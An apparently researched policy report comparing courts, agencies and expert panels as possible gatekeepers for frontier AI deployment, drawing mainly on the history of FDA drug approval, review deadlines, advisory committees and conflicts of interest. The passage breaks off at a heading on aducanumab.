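# Courts, agencies and expert panels as gatekeepers for high-stakes AI deployment

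## Judges, agencies and expert panels as gatekeepers

Governments require permission for some dangerous activities, such as selling a new medicine or running a nuclear reactor. In 2026, American lawmakers are weighing who should hold similar power over artificial intelligence. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend an AI model first and defend the order afterwards, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) describes a rival draft, circulated by the AI company Anthropic, that would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before it could stop anything.

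Both texts concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which several laws define by the amount of computation used to train them. Both would also set up a gatekeeper, a body that decides whether an activity may begin or continue. Most gatekeepers are courts, administrative agencies or panels of outside experts. They differ in how members are appointed and removed, who can bring a case, what evidence members see and whether they must explain their decisions publicly.

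### Courts

Few public officials have a safer job than a US federal judge. The President nominates judges and the Senate confirms them. Article III of the Constitution then lets them serve "during good Behaviour" and forbids Congress to cut their salaries. Congress can remove a judge only through impeachment by the House of Representatives and conviction by the Senate, and it has done so fewer than ten times since 1789.

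Judges have less control over what reaches them. Someone has to file a case before a court can act, and the judge then works mainly from what the parties submit. Opposing lawyers call rival experts and cross-examine them, which exposes weak claims fairly well when both sides have the data but poorly when only one does. In ex parte proceedings, such as police applications for search warrants, the judge hears only one side. Judges normally publish written reasons, though they may seal an opinion that would reveal secrets, and a higher court can reverse their decisions. Most judges are generalists who might hear a fraud trial one week and a patent dispute the next.

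### Agencies

An administrative agency is a body that carries out a statute on the government's behalf. It may be led by a single official, such as a cabinet secretary, or by a commission of several members. The President nominates these leaders, and the Senate usually has to confirm them. Salaried career staff, often including engineers, physicians or economists, work under them. An agency does not have to wait for someone to bring it a case. Depending on its statute, it can open an investigation, write binding rules, hold its own hearings and sue. Many agencies can also demand confidential data or ask for a further test, so their staff may see more evidence than a judge would.

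Agency heads have to give reasons for their decisions because the losing party can usually seek judicial review, in which a court later checks whether the agency decided lawfully. How closely the court looks depends on deference, the weight it gives the agency's own judgement. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, federal judges have decided for themselves what an unclear statute means, but they still give agencies considerable leeway on facts and technical predictions.

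Sometimes an agency becomes a gatekeeper under a law that Congress wrote for something else. After the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's model Fable in 2026, LawAI, an AI law think tank, called the outcome a "de facto licensing regime."

For most of a century, Congress tried to give some agency heads part of the job security that judges have. Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, served seven-year terms, and the President could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members without alleging any of these grounds. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that the restriction violated the separation of powers.

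Under that reasoning, the President can now probably dismiss at will the members of dozens of commissions besides the FTC that have similar protections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The majority's test was whether an agency executes a congressional mandate "against private parties." A commission that ordered a developer to withdraw a model would meet that test, so Congress could probably not create an AI commission whose members the President cannot dismiss at will.

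Some exceptions survive, at least for now. On the same day, the justices upheld job protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, citing its "distinct historical tradition." They left open the status of specialist courts outside Article III, such as the Tax Court. The Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling may also affect administrative law judges, who hear cases inside agencies. Anyone designing a specialist tribunal for AI would face the same legal uncertainty.

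The justices also disagreed about what job protection had achieved. The majority thought that protecting officials from dismissal by the President often makes them more subservient to Congress and does not make them neutral technicians. The dissenters, and Justice Gorsuch in a concurrence, suggested that Congress might never have given agencies such broad powers without that protection. Both points matter for AI because a legislature that distrusts the President's appointees has a reason to let judges decide on deployment instead.

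### Expert panels

An expert panel is a group of outside specialists whose vote on a case is either advisory or binding. Well-known advisory panels serve the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. Their members have other jobs. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers Regarding Advisory Committee Membership*, most are paid only for meeting days, serve for up to four years and meet one to four times a year. The agency asks the panel questions and, with the drug's maker, supplies most of the evidence.

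The public can usually watch expert panels at work. Marchsteiner's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* explains that federal advisory committees with at least one member from outside government must be transparent, have a balanced membership and hold open meetings. FDA panel members discuss the evidence aloud before they vote, whereas judges and agency heads do not deliberate in public.

Panels are weaker in how their members are chosen. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, agency heads have the final say over membership unless a statute or the President directs otherwise. After *Slaughter*, an official whom the President can dismiss at will may therefore pick the experts whose independence is supposed to reassure everyone else. It is not obvious that courts can remedy this. Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's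 Vaccine Advisers* reports that appeals judges puzzled over a lower court's order staying the Health Secretary's appointments to a vaccine committee, and one judge could not tell what authority the order was based on.

ACUS's *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide from the federal body that studies agency procedure, notes that the advisory committee statute contains no conflict-of-interest rules. Criminal conflict-of-interest law fills much of the gap because it covers "special government employees," and the FDA regulation on FindLaw gives nearly all voting members that status. Interested organisations choose the non-voting members, who need no technical expertise under the companion rule on FindLaw.

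### Four tests for a gatekeeper

Comparing a judge with a drug panel takes a common yardstick, and four qualities serve: independence, technical competence, speed and exposure to capture.

A body's independence depends on who can punish its members for a decision. The rules on appointment, terms, pay and removal are evidence of independence, but conduct is stronger evidence. Members who have ruled against the government that appointed them and kept their seats have shown a degree of independence that no statute can guarantee. A dismissal soon after an unwelcome vote shows a lack of independence, whatever the official explanation.

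Technical competence means the ability to understand the evidence and notice what a party has left out. Relevant facts include the members' training, the size of the staff, whether the body can run its own tests, and whether it has had to withdraw approvals or has made refusals that later proved needless. Smith (2024) observed in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that machine learning expertise was found in industry and academia but was lacking in the federal government.

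Smith, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, also thought that speed might be the most important attribute of an AI regulator. Speed here means the time from the first filing to the final decision, including appeals. A body that spends a year on routine cases may still act overnight in an emergency, so an average can mislead and each kind of case needs its own figure.

A gatekeeper is captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it regulates, or of the politicians who control it. Capture is related to a lack of independence, but they are not the same. A judge whom nobody can dismiss may still depend on one party for every fact in the case, while an official who could lose the job tomorrow may owe nothing to industry. A body's exposure to capture can be judged by who funds its work, where its members worked before and where they go next. Capture is harder to prove, since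 a decision that pleases a company may also be correct. The strongest sign is a ruling that contradicts the body's own technical staff without a published reason.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could limit presidential control after *Slaughter* by requiring a quorum before a commission acts, or a supermajority vote that includes at least one member of the minority party. But these rules would slow the agency down or leave it unable to act.

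### Who must act first

The effect of a stalled commission on the public depends on whether it has prior approval or a blocking power, regardless of who its members are. Prior approval means an activity may not go ahead until the gatekeeper says yes, while a blocking power means it may go ahead unless the gatekeeper stops it. In the United States, new drugs need prior approval. Large mergers are subject to a blocking power, so the companies may close the deal once a waiting period has run out unless a court stops them.

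Prior approval and a blocking power differ in what happens if the gatekeeper does not act in time. If a commission loses its quorum because the Senate has not confirmed new members, every release is halted under prior approval and allowed under a blocking power, although in neither case has anyone judged whether a model is safe.

A gatekeeper can err by allowing a harmful release or by blocking a safe one. If it is slow, which error it makes depends largely on whether developers can release a model by default while it is under review. In an illustration with invented numbers, developers finish 100 safe models and one dangerous one over several years. The gatekeeper takes six months to review each model and always reaches the right answer. Each month of waiting costs $10 million per safe model in lost sales and lost benefits to users, while the dangerous model does $500 million of harm each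 month it is on the market.

Under prior approval, the 100 safe models each wait six months, at a total cost of $6 billion, and the dangerous one is never released. Under a blocking power, no model waits, but the dangerous one does harm for six months before the gatekeeper blocks it, at a cost of $3 billion. The blocking power is cheaper on these numbers. In general, prior approval costs S × c × T and a blocking power costs D × h × T, where S and D are the numbers of safe and dangerous models, c is the monthly cost of delay per safe model, h is the monthly harm per dangerous model, and T is the number of months a decision takes. A faster gatekeeper would reduce both costs in the same proportion, so the blocking power would still be cheaper.

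The calculation changes if the harm comes all at once. If the dangerous model causes a single $20 billion disaster in its first week on the market, an order that arrives months later prevents none of the damage, even if the gatekeeper has doubled its speed.

| Invented case | Prior approval: cost of delay | Blocking power: cost of harmful release |
|---|---|---|
| Decision in six months, harm of $500 million a month | $6 billion | $3 billion |
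| Decision in three months, same harm | $3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Decision in six months, one disaster of $20 billion | $6 billion | $20 billion |
| Decision in three months, same disaster | $3 billion | $20 billion |

The argument for prior approval is strongest where harm is sudden or impossible to undo, as it is with some AI releases. Smith notes that when a developer uploads a whole model to the internet, anyone can download and modify it, and no later order will retrieve the copies. A rival state could also steal a model during training, before there is any release to approve, so Smith considers separate licences for the data centre, for training and for deployment.

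The invented gatekeeper was never wrong, but any real one will make mistakes. Suppose instead that the tests give no clear answer for 20 of the safe models and for the dangerous one. The result then depends on who has the burden of proof, meaning who must produce the evidence and loses if it falls short. If developers have the burden, the gatekeeper refuses all 21 models, which prevents the disaster but needlessly blocks 20 safe models. If the government has it, all 21 go ahead and the disaster happens. Smith described the science of AI evaluation in 2024 as still in its infancy, and the burden of proof will decide more cases when tests are less conclusive.

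A statute can also favor one outcome through the factors it requires the decider to weigh. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that Anthropic's draft requires the judge to consider the harm a blocking order would do, but has no matching instruction about the harm of leaving the model alone.

Some arrangements are mixed, such as a provisional order, which bans an activity temporarily and lapses unless confirmed within a set time. It lets a gatekeeper act on little evidence, but the activity can resume if officials then do nothing.

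### Measuring, deciding and checking

Gatekeeping involves measuring the risk, deciding whether it is acceptable and checking the decision. One agency can do all three, including hearing the appeal. That saves time, but the people who review a mistake may be close colleagues of those who made it. The FRONTIER Act would divide the work among independent evaluators (outside organisations that test a developer's models and review its safety claims), the Secretary of Commerce and a federal court.

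Dividing the jobs of measuring, deciding and checking makes sense because they call for different strengths. Measuring takes competence and access. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) would give evaluators access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have them report to the government and the developer simultaneously at least every six months. Deciding is partly a question of values, since someone has to judge how much danger to accept for how much benefit, and skill at testing models gives no special authority on that. Checking depends most on independence. A judge may not know whether a test result is right, but can see whether the agency ignored it or refused to hear the developer.

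Capture can happen at any of these points, and is probably easiest to overlook in measurement. If an evaluator defers to the developer, an honest official who relies on that evaluator will approve dangerous models in good faith. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available." The FRONTIER Act would make that harder by licensing evaluators, though developers would still choose and hire their own.

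Dividing the work also causes delays, since each body has to wait for the one before it. The FRONTIER Act would set a deadline for the most urgent handover, giving an evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary.

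## Drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration

Drug companies test their own products, and the FDA checks the results and decides whether a drug may go on sale. Courts become involved afterwards if someone sues. The FDA has worked this way since 1962. For about 25 years before that, a new drug could go on sale if the agency had not objected by a deadline.

### How the default changed

More than 100 Americans died in 1937 after taking a liquid medicine whose maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent. No law had required the company to test it for safety. The following year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required manufacturers to file an application with safety reports before selling a new drug. The application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the government postponed that date in writing, to the 180th day at the latest.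 To block the drug, officials had to notify the company, offer it a hearing and issue a refusal before the application took effect.

The 1938 Act therefore gave the government a waiting period in which it could block a drug. If officials did not act, the manufacturer could sell the drug. But the manufacturer bore the burden of proof, so officials could refuse a drug merely because the tests failed to show that it was safe.

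The thalidomide case showed how much this arrangement depended on individual reviewers. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell the drug, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, found the evidence inadequate and told the company so before each 60-day period expired, which started a new one. If she had missed a deadline, the drug could have gone on sale. She had still not approved it in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects in thousands of children. Merrell had meanwhile sent tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called trials, over which the FDA had little control.

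The *Drug Amendments of 1962* reversed the default for new drugs, which companies could previously sell unless the government objected. A company now needs approval, and the government has 180 days, or longer if the company agrees, to grant it or offer a hearing. If officials miss that deadline, the drug stays off the market. People who propose an "FDA for AI" usually have this rule in mind.

The amendments also required companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, with "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. In a 1973 ruling on drugs that had entered the market under the old rules, the Supreme Court described the change as a move to "affirmative approval". Outside scientists had reviewed about 4,000 of these drugs and found only 434 effective for every use their makers claimed. The drugs had previously had to pass only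 a safety test, so the figure is better evidence about the new effectiveness requirement than about the default.

Taking an approved drug off the market is harder than refusing to approve it. The government must give notice, offer a hearing and present new evidence, such as later clinical experience or results from a better test. The 1962 law makes one exception, which lets the Secretary in charge of the FDA suspend an approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards if he or she finds an "imminent hazard to the public health." Congress forbade the Secretary to delegate that power.

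### One application from start to finish

The 1962 amendments let the FDA require a company to submit animal results and a plan for the first trial before giving a new drug to people. The agency can also require the doctors running the trial to sign a promise to supervise the patients. The amendments require those doctors to tell patients that the drug is experimental and to obtain their consent, though the original text allowed exceptions where a doctor thought this was not feasible or was against the patient's interests.

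The FDA then has 30 days to object by imposing a "clinical hold." If it does nothing, the trial may begin, so the 1938 default still applies at this stage. That default is easier to defend for a trial than for a sale, because a trial involves a few dozen volunteers under medical supervision and the agency can halt it at any time.

Trials normally run in three phases. According to the FDA's public guide to drug development, phase 1 tests for a safe dose in 20 to 100 people, phase 2 gives the drug to up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in roughly 300 to 3,000. The guide estimates that about 70 per cent of drugs pass phase 1, a third of those pass phase 2, and 25 to 30 per cent of those pass phase 3. At those rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials pass all three phases. Companies themselves abandon most of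 the others, so much of the filtering happens before the FDA makes a final decision.

The company then submits its full application, for which the fee was about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026. Staff spend up to 60 days checking that the file is complete. A team of physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists then reviews it, often rerunning the company's analyses on individual patient records. Meanwhile, inspectors visit factories and trial sites. The agency may also ask an advisory committee for its opinion. A senior official then either approves the drug with an agreed label or sends the company a "complete response letter" listing what is wrong.

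A company that receives such a letter can fix the problems and resubmit. Resubmission seems to account for most of the variation in approval times. RAPS, a professional society for drug and device regulation professionals, reported on a study in which the length of the FDA's scientific review varied little (a standard deviation of two months), but resubmitted applications took 50 to 100 per cent longer to win approval. The researchers thought it was unclear who was responsible for that delay, since the company should have spotted the flaws but closer contact with the FDA might have helped.

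The company can also appeal a refusal to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Congress requires the judges to accept the FDA's findings of fact, including technical ones, if substantial evidence supports them. Only the applicant can bring this appeal. Patients or doctors who think the FDA has approved a dangerous drug must sue under general administrative law and first show standing, meaning that the decision has injured them personally.

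### Deadlines and safety

By the 1980s the drug industry and patients' groups, especially those representing people with AIDS, were complaining that the FDA took too long to review drugs. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes the act as a bargain in which companies paid fees, and the FDA used them to hire more staff and accepted review deadlines. The FDA had to review nine out of ten applications on time, within six months for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, and within twelve months for the rest. Congress cut the twelve-month deadline to ten months in 1997. Since the act was renewed in 2012, the review period for most wholly new drugs has started after the 60-day completeness check, so the targets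 are about eight and twelve months from submission.

If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees, but the drug still could not be sold without approval. Congress had found a way to speed up the agency's decisions without changing that default. This is the main lesson of the 1992 law for choosing between requiring prior approval and giving an agency the power to block.

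The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. It is hard to say how much the deadlines contributed, because the fees also paid for staff. Carpenter and colleagues report that the staff of the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005.

The deadlines changed when the FDA issued its decisions. Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated the chance that a drug still waiting would be approved in each month of review. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, that chance was eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth, and it fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Before 1992, approval had been unusually unlikely in the sixth month.

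Whether the rush did any harm is more controversial. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, first raised the question in 2008 with Evan James Zucker, a medical student, and Jerry Avorn, a professor of medicine, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), their data were the approval times of all new molecular entities (drugs with an active ingredient the FDA had not approved before) from 1950 to 2004. They used odds ratios, where 1 would mean no difference, to compare later problems with drugs approved in the two months before a deadline and drugs approved at other times.

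| Problem after approval | Odds ratio, 2008 study | Odds ratio, 2012 study |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 6.92 |
| New "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug label | 4.4 | 3.27 |
| Company discontinued a dosage form | 3.3 | 1.54 (not statistically significant) |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for withdrawals in the 2008 study was wide, from 1.3 to 27.8, because few drugs are ever withdrawn.

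The FDA objected immediately. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency could not replicate the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, deputy director of its drug centre, also pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter's team revised the analysis, and KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that the association remained.

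The 2012 study used 337 drugs and controlled for the disease treated, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. On the FDA's side, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this version too, writing in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables. When they corrected for both, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant."

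Neither side could run an experiment, and the drugs still under review near a deadline are not a random sample. A drug with a worrying side effect gives reviewers more to argue about, so its review may well last until the final month, and the drug may then cause harm that more review time would not have prevented. Drugs that miss the deadline differ in another way, because many of them were sent back to the company for more work.

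The mechanism Carpenter and colleagues suggest, based on records of advisory committee meetings, is that labels and plans for managing risks get too little attention in the final weeks. That is plausible, but the evidence for bunching is much stronger than the evidence for harm. Carpenter and colleagues also accept that quicker access to good drugs could outweigh any harm.

### Fees, jobs and reputation

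The same law gave critics their best argument that industry has captured the FDA. In 2008, drug companies' fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency expected to spend on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News. According to the FDA's budget summaries from the early 2020s, industry funded about two-thirds of its whole human drugs programme. These are shares of different budgets, so they do not give an exact trend, but the FDA clearly depends heavily on industry money.

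A company pays the fee when it applies and gets no refund if the FDA rejects the drug, so the fee does not buy approval. Companies are more likely to gain influence when the law is renewed every five years, because FDA officials then negotiate review targets with industry representatives. The current fees expire in September 2027. Officials who fear losing a large part of their payroll have a reason to agree to targets that companies like. The size of the fees cannot show whether a reviewer has ever approved a bad drug because of them.

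Another worry is that reviewers favour companies that might later hire them. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, writing in the *BMJ* in 2016, followed 55 people who had reviewed blood and cancer drugs for the FDA between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for the drug industry. The study covered one specialty and did not compare the decisions of people who left with those of people who stayed. Companies might hire former reviewers to reward leniency, but they would also hire them for knowing what the FDA looks for, which strict reviewers know too.

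In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter offered a rival explanation, arguing that FDA officials are mainly protecting the agency's standing with doctors, scientists, patients and Congress. An approved drug that kills people is a public disaster for the FDA, whereas patients who die waiting for a drug are much harder to see unless they organise, as people with AIDS did. This would explain why the agency was slow before 1992 and why it later sped up for certain diseases.

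In a 2004 article, Carpenter also used a mathematical model to show that a regulator nobody has captured could still seem to favour big, established companies. It would take longer to review unfamiliar firms because it knew less about them.

The 2012 study applies the idea to deadlines. A missed deadline is easy to count and quickly punished, while the damage from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. An agency that cares about its reputation could therefore rush decisions without favouring industry, and companies also lose money when a drug is withdrawn.

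The reputation theory is weak because it can explain almost anything the FDA does. Its supporters can attribute a strict decision to worry about scientists and a quick one to worry about patients. A fair test needs cases in which the company's wishes conflict with what the agency must do to keep its standing among experts. Refusals provide some evidence, but less than they seem to, because companies tend not to file hopeless applications.

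### Staff cuts and vouchers

The political side of capture has become more pressing since 2025. That March the health department, which includes the FDA, announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs but spare drug reviewers. Many other employees also left. The agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, after what *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) calls a mass staff exodus.

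The agency's leadership was also unstable. Richard Pazdur, who had led its cancer drug reviews for many years, took over the drug centre in November 2025 and announced his retirement about three weeks later. Marty Makary, the commissioner, left in May 2026. By July another senior official, Kyle Diamantas, was retreating from policies Makary had announced in journal articles, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*. In September the agency named permanent leaders for three of its product centres, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

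Makary's best-known change was the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which he launched in June 2025 without Congress having created it. The program promised a review in one to two months. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) describes how it worked: a drug qualified by fitting one of five national priorities, and the company received early and frequent contact with staff and a decision by a multidisciplinary council. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers," according to a conference report in RAPS's *DIA*.

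The agency awarded 22 vouchers and has awarded none since Makary left. The health department says the pilot is continuing, but Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the FDA had quietly shelved it and also appeared to have paused publishing its refusal letters. If so, outsiders have lost one of the few ways to check why the agency rejects drugs.

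It is too early to say whether the fast reviews were safe. Safety withdrawals are so rare that 22 drugs might not produce one even if the reviews were careless. The vouchers are better evidence about the FDA's independence. In November 2025 the Trump administration announced vouchers for Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk alongside agreements to cut the prices of their obesity drugs. Lower prices may be a good thing, but they have nothing to do with whether a drug is safe, and a company that wants a quick review now has a reason to please the White House. Companies also could not rely on the promise of a quick review, which seems to have lasted only as long as the official who made it. Kuntz (2026), in *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative*, notes that the awards stopped amid unstable leadership.

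### What happened when judges reviewed a drug

In September 2000, the FDA approved mifepristone, which doctors use with a second drug to end early pregnancies. Its conditions included a rule that patients receive the drug in person. The agency relaxed some conditions in 2016, stopped enforcing the in-person rule in 2021 and dropped it in 2023, so that pharmacies could mail the pills.

In November 2022 a group of doctors and associations opposed to abortion sued in Amarillo, Texas, where one judge, Matthew Kacsmaryk, heard nearly all civil cases. On 7 April 2023 he suspended the FDA's approval of the abortion drug mifepristone, more than 22 years after the agency had granted it, and gave the government a week to appeal. In February 2024 the publisher Sage retracted two of the papers he had relied on for the drug's dangers, citing undeclared conflicts of interest and problems with the research.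 A specialist reviewer can also rely on a bad paper, but the FDA has statisticians to check papers before it decides, and Kacsmaryk had none.

Higher courts undid the order without deciding the scientific question. The Supreme Court put it on hold two weeks later. That August the Fifth Circuit (2023), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, left the 2000 approval standing but ruled against the later relaxations, criticising how the FDA had handled the safety data on them. The Congressional Research Service's *Medication Abortion* explains that the court thought the challenge to the approval had probably come too late, because the law allows six years to sue over an agency's action. In June 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously threw the case out because the doctors lacked standing. They did not prescribe mifepristone and could not show that the FDA's decisions had injured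 them.

States then took over the litigation. KFF's *Louisiana v. FDA* (2026) lists the very different conclusions that judges reached about the FDA's 2023 decision. A federal court in Washington State upheld the decision in July 2025. In October a court in Hawaii held that the FDA had not properly explained why it kept so many restrictions. Louisiana sued the same month, arguing that the agency had kept too few. It said its Medicaid programme had paid $92,000 for emergency care for two women who had taken mifepristone from out of state.

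The FDA based its 2023 decision on a review of published studies, more than five years of side-effect reports and experience from the Covid-19 pandemic, and its staff had found "no new safety concerns." In September 2025, after pressure from anti-abortion groups and state attorneys general, the agency weakened its own defence by announcing a new review and citing a "lack of adequate consideration" behind its earlier approvals. Its lawyers continued to defend the rules in court.

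In April 2026, a district judge in Louisiana found that the state would probably win. But he paused the case so the FDA could finish its review, because he thought the balance of interests favoured waiting, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). On 1 May the Fifth Circuit overruled him and immediately restored the in-person rule nationwide. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan wrote of a practice "whose safety the agency admits was inadequately studied," as quoted in The Washington Times (2026). The judges could therefore say that they were holding the FDA to its own admission and did not need to assess the studies themselves. According to KFF, no federal court had previously compelled the agency to change the safety conditions on an approved drug.

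The drug's makers went to the Supreme Court the next day. Justice Alito suspended the ruling for a week, and on 14 May the full court blocked it while the litigation continues, with Alito and Justice Thomas dissenting, as KFF's *Supreme Court Leaves Mifepristone Access Unchanged* (2026) reports. Courts can evidently act much faster than the FDA, and here the rules for patients and pharmacies changed and changed back within days, before any judge had held a trial on the evidence.

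The case went back to the Fifth Circuit, where the FDA and the manufacturers argued that an in-person rule would "threaten chaos," according to Law360's *FDA, Drugmakers Urge 5th Circ. To Allow Abortion Pill By Mail*. Law360's *5th Circ. Appears Skeptical Of La. Abortion Pill Suit* reported that at a hearing on 9 September 2026 the judges pressed Louisiana's lawyer on whether the state had standing. The state's opponents say that if a few hospital bills are enough for standing, a state could challenge almost any federal policy that sends people to a doctor, such as a higher speed limit. If that argument wins, pharmacies can keep mailing the pills, and this case will end as the 2024 one did, without a final ruling on whether the FDA weighed the safety evidence properly.

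## Expert panels that advise on drugs and vaccines

The FDA can ask outside specialists to consider questions such as whether a drug is safe, which no judge in the mifepristone cases had to settle. It does this by asking one of its 30 or so advisory committees to discuss a product in public and vote on it. The agency usually chooses whether to hold a vote, and it does not have to follow the result.

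### How a committee reaches a vote

Each committee covers a field, such as cancer drugs or vaccines. The FDA normally asks the public for nominations and picks the members. But the health secretary or the FDA commissioner can also appoint people directly and remove them before their terms end, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report from Congress's auditors. The two committees that review opioid painkillers each have 11 core voting seats, including one for a consumer representative. The FDA can add temporary members who know a particular meeting's subject.

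Before a meeting, members disclose any investments, grants or consulting work linked to the topic, including those of a spouse or dependent child. If staff find a financial conflict, they either exclude the member or seek a waiver. The law allows a waiver when the FDA's need for the member's expertise outweighs the conflict, or when the interest is too small to matter. The FDA must publish the size of the interest and its reasons for granting the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting.

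GAO looked at 17 meetings of the opioid committees between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA sent 496 invitations, which led to 15 recusals and one waiver, for a member with $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The cancer drugs committee received 24 waivers over roughly the same period.

Outsiders can see each waiver the FDA grants for a financial conflict, but they cannot check it against a rule, because the FDA withdrew its guidance on these conflicts in 2019 and has not replaced it. The FDA can also let a member take part despite a relationship that merely looks bad, such as a close tie to someone at the company. It never publishes these permissions, which it issues at 27 per cent of meetings, according to Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*.

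Members of the public can speak at the meeting before the committee turns to the FDA's questions. Some questions are directly about whether to approve a drug. Others are narrower, and their wording can limit what a vote means. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) describes two cases in which the FDA asked whether approval of a cancer drug should wait for the results of a trial. The advisers said yes both times, but the agency approved both drugs before the results arrived.

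### How often the FDA follows the vote

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) examined 376 voting meetings of FDA advisory committees from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation 22 per cent of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee. Departures were more common when the committee was divided and when it was considering the safety of a product already on sale.

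Daval and colleagues studied drug committees from 2010 to 2021 and found that the FDA had acted in line with 262 of 298 votes, or 88 per cent. But they reported the opposite direction of disagreement, with the FDA usually more lenient than its advisers. The main reason seems to be how long each team waited before counting. Zhang's team stopped one year after the meeting, while Daval's also checked what had happened by November 2022. Their figures for new drugs show how the picture changes:

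| Disagreements over new drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee in favour, FDA had not approved | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| Committee against, FDA had approved | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

After one year, the FDA was stricter than the panel in 22 of 30 disagreements, almost exactly the share that Zhang's team found. By 2022 it was more lenient in 20 of 25. The later total is smaller because it leaves out votes that a second meeting replaced. Much of the early strictness was only delay, because companies fixed the problems the FDA had raised and reapplied.

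The later leniency is harder to judge. When the FDA approved a drug that its advisers had opposed, the median wait after the vote was 700 days, compared with 74 days after a favourable vote, so new evidence had often appeared. But the agency rarely asked the committee to review that evidence. Only eight meetings in 12 years revisited a question that advisers had already voted on.

Committees may decide fewer cases than the 88 per cent agreement rate suggests. FDA officials may find the advice convincing, or the advisers may reach a conclusion that officials had already reached. Daval and colleagues also raise the possibility that the agency sets up the meeting to favour the answer it wants.

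### Members' financial ties

The best-known study of conflicts, Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 committee members cast between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial tie only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote in the company's favour than members with no ties (odds ratio 1.49). The odds ratio was 4.97 for members who sat on that company's advisory board and no competitor's. For a member who would otherwise be equally likely to vote either way, these ratios correspond to a 60 per cent and an 83 per cent chance of siding with the company.

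Members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with no ties, perhaps because a doctor who works for every firm in the field has little reason to favour one of them. A rule excluding everyone with industry money would therefore remove many experts who show no measurable bias. The study cannot show whether the money changed anyone's mind, since companies may prefer to hire advisers who already believe in the drug.

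A biased vote also may not change the result. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reported on research arguing that members' conflicts had little practical effect on the outcome of votes. One or two biased members on a committee of 11 will rarely change the majority, though they may in a close vote.

The FDA has paid less attention to the members who speak for patients and consumers. Kanter and Mankowitz checked 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022 and found that 38 per cent included a patient or consumer representative who was active in an advocacy group with drug company funding. At 11 per cent of meetings, the group had received money from the company whose drug was under review. They did not test whether these ties affected votes. Consumer representatives with such ties were most common on the committee on nervous system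 drugs, where they attended 89 per cent of meetings, yet that committee also cast a well-known vote against a company.

### Aducanumab

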